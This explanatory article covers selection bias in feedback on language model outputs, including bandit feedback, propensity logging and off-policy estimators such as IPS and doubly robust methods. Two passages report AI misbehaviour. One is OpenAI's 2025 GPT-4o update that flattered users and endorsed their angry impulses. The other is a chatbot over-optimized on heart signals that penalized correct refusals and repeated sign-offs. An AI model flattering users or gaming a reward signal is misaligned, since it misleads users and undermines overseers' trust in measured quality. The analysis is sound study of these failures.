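# Selection bias when only a learner's own sampled outputs receive feedback

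## What it means to label only the outputs a learner samples

Selection bias arises when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from the cases someone wants to know about. In machine learning, a system can cause this bias when a person or another model rates only the outputs it produces, and not those it could have produced instead. The ratings are then mostly for outputs the system already favoured. Anyone who wants to use them to judge or train a different system has to infer from them how good the outputs that were rarely or never rated are.

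Much of the recent work on this problem concerns language models, which take a piece of text (the prompt) and continue it one word or word fragment at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next fragment a probability, and the software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn fragments gives the probability of the whole output. A language model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. The policy whose outputs people rated is the *logging policy*, written π0. The policy someone wants to evaluate or improve is the *target policy*, π, which might be a retrained version of the logging policy or a different model.

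### Full information, noisy labels and bandit feedback

Suppose a bank wants to sort customer messages into 77 categories, and an annotator has marked the right category for each message. Each mark determines the score of all 77 possible answers, since one is right and the other 76 are wrong. This is called full information, and it lets the bank use these messages to score any classifier, including one built later.

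Now suppose the annotator mislabels one message in ten. The result is a fixed dataset with noisy labels. The mislabelled messages still have labels, and the classifier did not affect which messages received them.

When the bank uses a classifier without an annotator, the classifier sends each message to one department, and the bank records only whether that was the right place. A correct choice still identifies the message's category, but a wrong one rules out a single category and leaves 76 possible. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe data of this kind, in which only the output the system produced receives a rating, as *bandit feedback*. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, because a gambler who pulls one lever learns nothing about what the others would have paid.

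Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, ran something close to the bank's experiment with two small language models, simulating the feedback from known labels. After 5,000 logged interactions, the smaller model was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the same model trained on full labels. The set-up probably helped keep this loss modest. The logging policy chose a category uniformly at random a tenth of the time, so every category had some chance of being tried, and there were only 77 categories. A language model writing a paragraph has far more possible outputs.

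*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in text generation. A policy picks one of many candidate prompts, a language model uses it to write a film description, and the user clicks or doesn't. The user never sees the descriptions that the other prompts would have produced, so the log contains no feedback on them.

### A small example

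For example, a prompt might have four possible outputs, A, B, C and D. Each has some chance of earning a thumbs-up, and everyone who sees an output rates it.

| Output | Probability under π0 | Probability under π | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

If π0 answers the prompt 1,000 times, the log will hold about 700 ratings of A (350 of them thumbs-up), 250 of B (150) and 50 of C (45), for an average of 0.545. The target policy π would average 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.80. The 0.545 figure correctly measures π0, but anyone deciding whether to switch to π needs to know π's average, and collecting more ratings in the same way only makes the estimate for π0 more precise.

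Swaminathan and Joachims call logs like this both biased and incomplete, and the example has both faults. The bias is in the proportions. A makes up 70% of the log and C only 5%, although C is the best output and the one π would mostly produce. Because all three outputs appear, an analyst who knows how often π0 produces each can correct this bias by counting the rare ones more heavily (importance weighting).

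The log is incomplete because a user who saw A never rated C, and nobody rated D. Every record would be the same whether D's chance of a thumbs-up were 0.2 or 0.95. A policy that always answered with D would do very badly in the first case and better than π in the second. Even a million more samples from π0 would not show which case is true, because D lies outside π0's support (the outputs to which it gives nonzero probability). The target policy in the table also never produces D, so its value does not depend on D's chance of a thumbs-up.

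### A wrong label and an absent one

Suppose 10% of clicks, chosen at random, are recorded as the opposite thumb. An output with a true thumbs-up chance of p will then have an observed rate of 0.1 + 0.8p. C's 0.9 appears as 0.82 and B's 0.6 as 0.58, while A's stays at 0.5. Anyone who knows the flip rate can recover the true chance. For C, (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. Yuan tested this type of correction on feedback flipped at a known rate, and it recovered most of the calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) achieved with clean feedback.

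The flip rate is often unknown. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) sorts the usual remedies into three families: estimating how often each true label turns into each wrong one and correcting for it, using loss functions that tolerate wrong labels, and filtering out examples whose labels look suspect. These remedies are not guaranteed to work, because noise that varies from one example to the next generally can't be identified without strong assumptions.

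But all of these methods start from a rating, and D has none, so there is no flip rate to invert and no suspect rating to discard. Only a rating of D, or an assumption that ties D to outputs people did rate, would help. Conversely, sampling D a thousand times would not correct flipped ratings.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, make the same distinction for public decision systems, between *label bias* and *selection bias*. One of their examples of label bias is an algorithm for enrolling patients in a health programme, whose evaluation used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Costs understated the needs of Black patients, who typically had lower costs than white patients with similar needs. A better measure of need fixes that. Their example of selection bias is bail. A detained defendant cannot miss the trial,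 so the outcome that a risk score is supposed to predict does not exist for that defendant, and measuring released defendants more carefully does not supply it.

One way to handle missing feedback is to estimate it. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains a writing assistant that produces several drafts and predicts the user's reaction to each, although the user sees and replies to only one. For the discarded drafts, the researchers generate replies with a simulated user and train on those. Every draft then has feedback, but there are no real replies to check the simulated ones against. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) states that in criminal justice, too, all methods for filling in missing outcomes rest on assumptions that nobody can verify.

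### Preference pairs and reward models

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They usually start with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of good answers. They then sample two outputs for a prompt and ask a rater which is better, which yields a *preference pair*. They train a *reward model* on many such pairs. It takes a prompt and an output and returns a number predicting how people would judge the output. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

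*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the last two stages as the standard pipeline of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers often add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from where it started.

The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each output y a score r(y) and sets the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ at

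exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The method is old but still in use. *From Weights to Words* (2026) fits people's choices with a version called Bradley-Terry-Luce.

A set of pairs has the same structure as a thumbs-up log. The pair is the output, the rater's choice is its rating, and the log contains ratings only for pairs that somebody sampled. If developers draw both members of each pair independently from π0 in the example, 35% of the pairs will compare A with B, 7% A with C and 2.5% B with C. The other 55.5% will show the same output twice, and no pair will contain D.

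The Bradley-Terry model fills in some of the missing comparisons. If raters prefer B to A by two to one and C to A by four to one, the model implies that they would prefer C to B by two to one, even if nobody ever compared C with B. This inference is reliable only if a single score per output explains people's choices. The model can't do this for D, because no comparison links D to the other outputs, so any score for D fits the choices equally well. A reward model built on a neural network will still give D a score, based on whatever D has in common with the outputs in its training data.

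### Loans, bail and advertisements

Lenders faced this problem long before people rated chatbot outputs. A bank sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes. Liu and colleagues note that credit analysts call their attempts to correct for the missing outcomes *reject inference*, and cite findings that tests on approved applicants misstate how accurate and fair a lending algorithm would be across all applicants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the general situation its usual name, with bail as the main case. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if a judge releases the defendant.

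In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working on data from a microlending company whose loan officers approved or refused each application. A model stricter than the officers was easy to check, because repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had granted. But there were no repayment records for applicants whom the officers had refused and the model would have accepted. Without further assumptions, an analyst can only put bounds on how the model compares with the officers, and the distance between those bounds grows in proportion to the share of such applicants. A model that would extend credit to new people is therefore harder to evaluate than one that mostly agrees with past decisions, though it is presumably the more interesting model.

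Wei (2020) points out in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* that a bandit learner always sees the result of its choice, while a lender who refuses an applicant sees no result. In this respect, a fully rated language model log is better than the lender's records, since every output has a rating, good or bad.

The other early cases, and most of the methods, came from search engines, recommendation systems and advertising platforms. Their logs record what the system knew about the user, what it showed and whether the user clicked, but not whether the user would have clicked on something else. The traditional way to find out is an A/B test, in which the company runs each candidate system on live users and collects new data for it. As Swaminathan and Joachims observe, this works for comparing a handful of candidates, but not for a training procedure that has to compare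 thousands of slightly different policies.

### Why the label is missing

How much an analyst can recover depends on why the labels are missing. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) defines labels as *missing at random* if, given the recorded attributes, whether an outcome is visible carries no further information about it. Otherwise they are *missing not at random*. The term "missing at random" is slightly misleading, because it allows a great deal of deliberate selection. For example, if a judge released people strictly by age and criminal record, outcomes would be missing at random for an analyst who had both facts, but not if the judge also considered the defendant's manner in court, which no file records.

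Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the harder case as normal wherever people make the decisions. They use the fact that courts often assign judges more or less at random, so a defendant detained by a strict judge might have been assigned a lenient one and left an outcome on record. Even then, they consider the conditions for an exact answer very strong, and they derive bounds for cases where those conditions fail.

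Missing ratings are much easier to analyze when the outputs are sampled from a language model. Which output appears depends on the prompt and a random draw, not on what the user will think of it, so the ratings of outputs that never appeared are missing at random, given the prompt. The analyst also needs positivity, which means that everything of interest had some chance of being selected. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) states both conditions for preference pairs and notes that developers can secure positivity by choosing pairs with some randomness. Output D meets the first condition but not the second, so its rating is missing at random but cannot be recovered.

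The favourable position also disappears when users choose whether to rate. Suppose satisfied users rate 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%. The thumbs-up share for π0 then falls from 0.545 to 0.23. Running π and averaging its ratings would not help much, because the share would be 0.50 for a policy whose true value is 0.80. Sampling from the target policy removes the selection due to π0 but not the selection due to users' choices.

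Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system that scored 34% on raw feedback and 83% after correction, though the case comes from their own earlier filing. In their simulations, the raw average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 points. Statistical models missed by 4 to 13 points when given rough outside knowledge of how often pleased and displeased users click, and by 22 to 33 without it. This knowledge helps because a topic may get few thumbs-up when its answers are bad or when they are good but users rarely click, and the counts alone cannot distinguish the two.

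Feedback can also mislead when it is inferred from what users do rather than from ratings. Wang and colleagues study actions such as copying an answer, which happens only if the user both likes the answer and has a reason to copy it. People copy good factual answers into their notes but rarely copy conversation, even when they enjoy it. If a developer counted every uncopied answer as bad, the resulting reward model would score conversation too low.

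## Recording the feedback so that it can be reweighted

To count rare outputs more heavily, an analyst has to know how rare each one was. A logged output's *propensity* is the probability with which the logging policy produced it, and its *importance weight* is the target policy's probability of producing it divided by the propensity. In the four-output example, C has a propensity of 0.05 and π produces it 70% of the time, so each rating of C gets a weight of 14, while each rating of A gets about 0.14. If someone mistakenly recorded C's propensity as 0.10, its weight would halve, the estimate of π's value would fall from 0.80 to about 0.49, and the analyst would keep π0, the worse policy.

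Propensities are hard to reconstruct afterwards, so developers need to store them when the model produces the output, along with several other things.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The full input, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns | The target policy's probability for the output depends on all of it |
| The output, as the exact sequence of word fragments | The same text can break into fragments in several ways, each with its own probability |
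| The probability of each fragment at the moment of sampling | These give the propensity |
| The model version and the software that ran it | A change in either changes the probabilities |
| Temperature and truncation settings | They determine which outputs were possible |
| For a comparison, both outputs and the rule for choosing the pair | The rating belongs to the pair |
| The rating, and whether the user saw a request for one | Ignoring a request differs from never receiving one |
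| Whether the user chose the model | People who choose a model may judge it differently from people who get it by chance |

An entry that records only the winner of a comparison is nearly useless, because A beating B is a different result from A beating C. The entry also needs the rule for choosing the pair, because the pair's propensity depends on it. If a developer draws two outputs independently, the pair's propensity is the product of the two outputs' propensities. That product is wrong if the developer draws eight outputs and shows raters the two with the highest predicted scores. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) warn of the same problem in training, where some systems drop responses because of their reward or postpone long ones, so the remaining responses are no longer a plain sample from the model.

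### When the logging policy never varies

Developers can set a language model to pick the most probable continuation every time. In the example, this deterministic π0 would answer with A on all 1,000 occasions, with a propensity of 1. A's weight would be 0.1, and there would be no ratings of B and C, which make up 90% of what π produces. The weighted average would be 0.05 whether C was excellent or terrible. Even perfect records could not correct this, because reweighting needs at least some ratings of B and C.

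Such a log can look varied because different prompts get different answers, but using a rating from one prompt to judge an output on another requires a model of how ratings carry over between prompts. Yuan's classifier avoided the problem by choosing a random category a tenth of the time. Ordinary sampling from a language model also adds randomness, as long as the settings don't remove too much of it.

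### The propensity of a whole text

A text's propensity is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens*, which are words or word fragments. For 500 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the product is below 10⁻⁴⁸, so software stores the logarithms of the probabilities and adds them.

The weight is the exponential of π's summed log probabilities minus π0's. Small differences per token can produce a large weight over a long text. If π gives each of 500 tokens 1.01 times the probability that π0 does, the weight for the whole text is about 145.

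Some training methods weight each token by its own ratio instead. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that the two kinds of weight are unbiased for different quantities. A token's ratio corrects for the probability of that token given the text before it, but not for the probability of the earlier text. Per-token weighting requires a log of every token's probability, from which the total can also be computed for the other method.

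### Outputs that truncation makes impossible

A language model turns its raw scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax, which never returns exactly zero. *Temperature* divides the scores first, so a low temperature makes likely tokens likelier and rare ones rarer, though still possible. Truncation removes tokens altogether. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total reaches p. Both then rescale the survivors to sum to one. After the words "The film was", for example, the probabilities might be:

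| Next token | Softmax | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| long | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.316 |
| dull | 0.15 | 0 | 0.158 |
| luminous | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Under either setting, every review that begins "The film was luminous" has a propensity of exactly zero, however good the rest is, because removing any one of a text's tokens makes the whole text impossible to sample. If truncation removed 2% of the probability at each position, about 98% of the 200-token texts that the untruncated model writes would contain at least one removed token, so the logging policy could never produce them.

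This may not be visible in the log, because some software reports the softmax value even when it samples from the truncated distribution. "Good" would then appear with a propensity of 0.50 instead of 0.526. Li and colleagues' remedy is for the sampler to report the distribution it drew from. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a method that goes further. The software saves the list of tokens that survived truncation at each step and applies it to the new policy during training, so both policies choose from the same tokens. The weights are then valid, but only for this restricted version of the new policy. An analyst evaluating the unrestricted policy still has no ratings for the texts that truncation ruled out.

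### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and train the model with another. The two programs can compute different probabilities for the same text, even with the same model weights (the learned numbers that define the model), because they round differently and add numbers in a different order.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows this in one sentence of a mathematics answer. At most positions the two programs gave nearly the same probabilities. At one position, the most likely token was "that" under the sampling program but a colon and a line break under the training program. Across training batches the average gap was small, but the largest gaps in log-probability came close to 1, and a gap of 1 multiplies or divides a token's weight by about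 2.7.

The researchers then built a sampling program that matched the trainer exactly, and used it to test whether the mismatch alone could harm training. With the standard sampler, a model's average training reward peaked at 0.574 and then fell to 0.255, while with the matching sampler it reached 0.753.

The gaps are worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, because a rounding difference can send a token to different parts. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the component of the weight that comes from the disagreement. In one trained model it averaged 0.16, but its square averaged 22.9 because a few tokens had very large weights. Their bound on the random error of an exactly weighted update was more than twenty times the bound without weighting. The usual remedy is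 to cap the weights, which adds some bias but greatly reduces the noise.

Mismatch can also arise from age, because the sampler may run an older copy of the model than the trainer. Li and colleagues separate this error from rounding error by having the trainer also compute each token's probability under the old copy, which is possible only if someone recorded which version the sampler used. In their experiments, the rounding error stayed roughly constant, while the error from age grew as training went on. When the sampler was never updated, weighting stopped working for one small model at step 11, when the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted samples the batch was equivalent to) fell below half the actual number.

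A feedback log should include the sampler's own probabilities, since recomputing them later gives the propensities of a slightly different policy. Yu and colleagues require the value recorded at sampling. Using recorded probabilities doesn't completely fix training, though. In another experiment in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, reward collapsed to near zero with recomputed probabilities and still fell to about 0.4 with recorded ones, compared with 0.93 when the sampler matched the trainer. Even with recorded probabilities, the trainer was improving its own version of the policy, which differed from the one that generated the text.

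### Who chooses to rate

Propensities describe how the model chose its outputs but not how users chose which ones to rate, and most users rate almost nothing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot received a heart.

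Users leave outputs unrated for many reasons. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, found that these included not knowing about the feedback option (34.6%) and lacking the time or interest (26.9%). Neither reason is evidence about the answer. In the copying data that Wang and colleagues study, a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act, so the other three combinations are all recorded as no copy. Recording whether the interface asked for a rating separates users who weren't asked from those who were asked but didn't respond. If the interface asks a random share of users, the analyst also knows the probability of being asked and can measure how response rates vary between kinds of output, although users still decide whether to respond.

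The direction of the bias also depends on the product and the type of feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of users of Anthropic's Claude who clicked a thumb in October 2024 clicked thumbs-up, but cautions that these users are a "self-selected subset". Nam and colleagues classified the tone of developers' follow-up messages and found that about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive.

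Han and colleagues trained a reward model on such signals to predict hearts, treating every message that received none as a negative example. Hearts clustered in areas such as companionship and personal writing, and users seldom gave them to refusals, so the reward model sometimes penalized correct refusals. When the researchers gave its score more weight in training the chatbot, users left 28% more hearts in a live test, but scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Optimizing strongly for the reward model's score could also make the chatbot repeat sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts, which is evidence that it predicted hearts well but not that hearts measured helpfulness.

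OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a better-known case. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. Among other changes, the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The account doesn't separate the effect of who rated from that of what raters liked. Results from a small live test before release had also looked good, so ratings from more users might not have prevented the mistake.

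### A pilot with a small choice to log

Sometimes the choice to record is much smaller than a whole text. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) studied a health coach built on a language model. They did not change the text generator, and treated each turn as two decisions: which tool to use (none, web search, code or email) and whether to answer concisely or in detail. In 350 turns, most of the eight combinations can recur often enough for a statistical model to estimate their probabilities, whereas a particular paragraph will probably appear only once.

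The researchers had no recorded propensities, so they fitted classifiers to predict each decision from the conversation and the user's characteristics. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. The researchers capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. Participants rated 280 turns, a rate of 80%, which is much higher than in ordinary products. The researchers used a separate model to estimate the chance that a turn would be rated.

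Always using a tool had the highest estimated combined score, 0.304 against 0.044 for never using one, but it looked worse on both task results and satisfaction for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. These findings are fragile because the pilot had only seven users, an average of fewer than two in each of the four subgroups. The higher combined score also depends on the researchers' literacy-dependent weighting, since always using a tool scored slightly lower than never using one on the two overall components they report separately.

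### Who chooses the model

Letting users pick a model introduces another selection bias. Suppose half of all users like short summaries and half like long ones, and everyone gives a thumbs-up 90% of the time to the kind they prefer and 30% of the time to the other. A terse model and a wordy model would each get a thumbs-up 60% of the time if all users rated both. But if 90% of the users who like short summaries choose the terse model, while those who like long ones split evenly, the logged rates will be 69% for the terse model and 80% for the wordy one.

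*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) represents the problem as a causal graph with five variables: the context X (the prompt and other recorded inputs), the user's unrecorded state U, the chosen model A, the output M and the rating Y. The user's state affects both the choice of model and the rating. The model affects the rating only through its output, and the user's state has no direct effect on the output once the context and model are fixed.

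Their solution adds two sources to the log. One is a small experiment that assigns models at random. The other is replay, in which the developer reruns each model on stored contexts. The argument goes as follows:

1. Random assignment makes the model independent of the user's state. Since that state doesn't directly affect the output either, the people who see a given output in the experiment are a fair sample of users with that context.
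2. Their average rating for context x and output m, written r*(x, m), is therefore an unbiased score for that output.
3. Replay shows how often model a produces each output in context x. Averaging r*(x, M) over those outputs gives the model's value in that context, and averaging over contexts gives its overall value.

Step 1 fails in the log. In the example, 64% of the people who saw a terse summary like short summaries, compared with half of all readers, so their average rating is higher than the average across all readers would be. Knowing the output's exact propensity under the terse model would not correct this bias.

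Replay makes a small experiment more useful, because analysts can learn a scoring rule from all its ratings and apply it to every model's outputs. With a large experiment, they could just average the ratings for each model.

The result holds only if replay reproduces what the models would have done in use and the experiment includes the kinds of output being scored. Ratings must also mean the same thing in every source, and the experiment's contexts must represent the population of interest. The method covers only single exchanges, because in a longer conversation the user's state influences later messages and, through them, later outputs. The graph also has no variable for whether a user rates at all. If only 0.6% of the experiment's participants responded, randomly assigning models would not make those respondents representative.

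Jin and Syrgkanis tested ways of combining the sources on real model outputs, but they simulated the log and the experiment by resampling. In the summarization test, 20 models summarized 48 news articles, and the test measured *regret*, the average loss from recommending a model other than the best for each article. With 2,000 log entries and 20 randomized ratings, using the experiment alone gave a regret of 0.0170, against 0.0128 for the best method that used the log. With 200 randomized ratings, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128. Differences of a few thousandths may be noise, because the experiment-only method's regret at 20 ratings dropped to 0.0140 in the runs with a larger log, even though it doesn't use logged ratings. Using the log alone also did nearly as well as the best method, so this test shows little practical harm from users' choice of model.

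The coding test used proposed fixes for real software issues. It varied how much the reward depended on whether a fix worked rather than on qualities such as its size and focus. When success had little weight, one of the best methods used the log only to learn a compact description of each fix, and learned the scores from the experiment. Above a weight of about 0.25, methods that also learned from logged outcomes did better than it, because the compact description captured a fix's style much better than whether it worked.

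## Estimating how a different policy would have been rated

With propensities on record, an analyst can estimate how users would have rated π without showing them any of its outputs. The quantity to estimate is π's *value*, V(π), which is the average reward of the outputs it would produce. For one prompt, multiplying and dividing by π0 turns an average over π's outputs into an average over π0's:

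V(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

= Σ π0(y) × [π(y) / π0(y)] × r(y)

Here r(y) is the average reward of output y, and the ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w. The second line is the average of weight times reward over outputs drawn from π0, and the log is a sample of exactly those outputs. Averaging over its n ratings gives the *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) estimate:

V_IPS = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ

Statisticians call this change of distribution importance sampling. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) cites work on it from 1951. The estimate is unbiased if the propensities are correct and π0 can produce every output that π can, so its average over repeated logs equals V(π). In the four-output example, that average is the true value, 0.80.

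The variance of the estimate is the average of w²r², minus V(π)², all divided by n. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that this variance has no upper limit, because a propensity can be arbitrarily close to zero. In the example, the weights on A, B and C (0.143, 0.8 and 14) have a mean square of about 10, compared with 1 when the two policies are identical. With 1,000 logged ratings, the standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and its average) is 0.091. With 1,000 fresh ratings of π's own outputs, it would be 0.013, and 19 fresh ratings would give the same precision as the 1,000 logged ones.

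Most of this noise comes from how often C happens to appear. The log should contain about 50 ratings of C, but 57 would be unsurprising and would give an estimate of about 0.89. With 67 ratings, the estimate would exceed 1, which is impossible for a share of thumbs-up.

### Capping the weights

*Clipped* IPS caps the weights at a maximum, M:

V_clip = (1/n) Σ min(wᵢ, M) rᵢ

When rewards can't be negative, clipping can only lower the average estimate. With M = 10 the average in the example falls to 0.62 and the standard error to 0.065. With M = 5 the average is about 0.40, below π0's 0.545, so an analyst would probably keep the worse policy.

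Whether clipping helps depends on how many ratings the log contains. With 1,000 ratings, clipping at 10 roughly doubles the total error (bias and noise combined), from 0.09 to 0.19. With 100 ratings, clipping reduces the error slightly, from 0.29 to 0.27. The results differ because more ratings reduce the noise but not the bias from clipping.

Kimura and Hino describe two gentler options, both developed for training models on data that differ from the data they will be used on. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half reduces C's weight from 14 to 3.7. The other replaces the denominator with a mixture of the two policies, (1 − λ)π0 + λπ, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, C's weight becomes 6.1. Both still introduce bias, and someone has to choose the power or λ.

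### Dividing by the total weight

The *self-normalized* estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V_SN = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If C appears 57 times, the numerator and denominator of this fraction both rise, and the estimate is 0.81 instead of 0.89. The estimate's variance is roughly the average of w²(r − V)², divided by n, which gives a standard error of 0.032 in the example. An estimate from the same log is now about as precise as one from 155 fresh ratings, instead of 19. It is slightly biased, but the bias here is only about −0.001 and shrinks as the log grows.

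*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) notes that the self-normalized estimate always stays within the range of possible rewards. Its standard error also doesn't depend on where the rating scale starts. If thumbs were recorded as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, the standard error of plain IPS would double to 0.18, while the self-normalized one would stay at 0.032.

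Self-normalization doesn't always help. In synthetic tests, *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) found that it reduced error when some weights were very high, made little difference in another setting and slightly increased error in a third. Self-normalization can also hide the fact that an output is missing from the log. If π0 never produced C, the self-normalized estimate would be a plausible 0.57 or so, however good or bad C was.

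### Predicting the ratings instead

The *direct method* uses no weights. The analyst trains a reward model on the log and averages its predictions, q, over the outputs π would produce:

V_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y π(y | xᵢ) q(xᵢ, y)

For a language model, the inner sum has too many terms to compute, so the analyst samples outputs from π and averages their predicted rewards. This estimate needs no propensities and has little variance. Its bias is the reward model's average error on π's outputs.

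Suppose the reward model has learned mostly from A and B, and predicts 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 for the four outputs. The direct estimate is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.59. This is too low because the model underrates C, which makes up 70% of what π produces. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, identify this as a general weakness, because analysts usually fit the reward model without considering π. The model may therefore be accurate on outputs that π rarely produces and poor on those it produces often.

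### Correcting the predictions with the log

The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the direct one and adds a weighted average of the reward model's errors on the logged outputs:

V_DR = V_DM + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, yᵢ))

The idea came from older statistical work on missing data, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied it to logged decisions. In the example, the reward model predicts A and B correctly but underestimates C by 0.3. The correction averages 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which brings the estimate from 0.59 back to 0.80.

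The method is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is right. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues show that its bias is exactly the average, over π's outputs, of the reward model's error multiplied by (1 − true propensity / recorded propensity). In the earlier case where C's propensity is recorded as 0.10 instead of 0.05, the product for C is −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15, and the bias is 0.7 times that, or about −0.105. The doubly robust estimate would therefore average about 0.70, which is closer to the true value of 0.80 than IPS (0.49) or the direct method (0.59).

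The table compares the methods on 1,000 logged ratings from the example, with correct propensities. The true value is 0.80.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | Worth in fresh ratings | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.80 | 0.091 | 19 | The policies are similar and the propensities accurate |
| Clipped IPS, M = 10 | 0.62 | 0.065 | Biased | The log is small and a few weights are extreme |
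| Self-normalized | 0.80 | 0.032 | 155 | The propensities are accurate but the weights uneven |
| Direct | 0.59 | 0 for a fixed reward model | Biased | There are no propensities, and the reward model is reliable on π's outputs |
| Doubly robust | 0.80 | 0.042 | 91 | The propensities are accurate and the reward model is fairly good |

Self-normalization does better than the doubly robust method here because the reward model predicts 0.6 for C, whose true value is 0.9. Dividing by the total weight has roughly the same effect as a doubly robust correction that predicts 0.80 for every output, and 0.80 is closer to C's true value. Even with perfect predictions, the doubly robust standard error would be 0.030 rather than zero, because users' ratings of the same output vary and the weights magnify that variation.

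Dudík, Erhan and colleagues tested three of the methods on nine public classification datasets. For each example, they hid the result of every answer except one chosen at random, then compared the estimates with the true error rates. IPS and the doubly robust method were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates were less noisy. The direct method had a much larger bias because its simple linear model fitted the data badly. However, uniformly random logging is an easy case for weighting because no propensity is very small.

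### Logged human rankings

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) applies these estimators to human feedback on language models. In its set-up, the logging policy draws a ranked list of K responses from L candidates, and a person reorders the list by preference. A policy earns a reward of 1 if its top response is also the person's favourite and 0 otherwise, so its value is the probability that the two match.

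Plain IPS works badly here because it weights each ordered list, and seven responses can appear in 5,040 orders. But under the authors' model of preferences, the person's favourite depends only on which responses are on the list, and not on their order. The researchers therefore weight each *set* of responses, S:

V_SetIPS = (1/n) Σ [ν(Sᵢ) / ν0(Sᵢ)] × π(favourite | Sᵢ)

Here ν and ν0 are the probabilities that the target and logging policies draw that set. The last factor is π's probability for the favourite divided by its total probability for all the responses in the set. If the person ranks all L candidates, both policies have the same set, every weight is 1, and the problem of missing feedback disappears.

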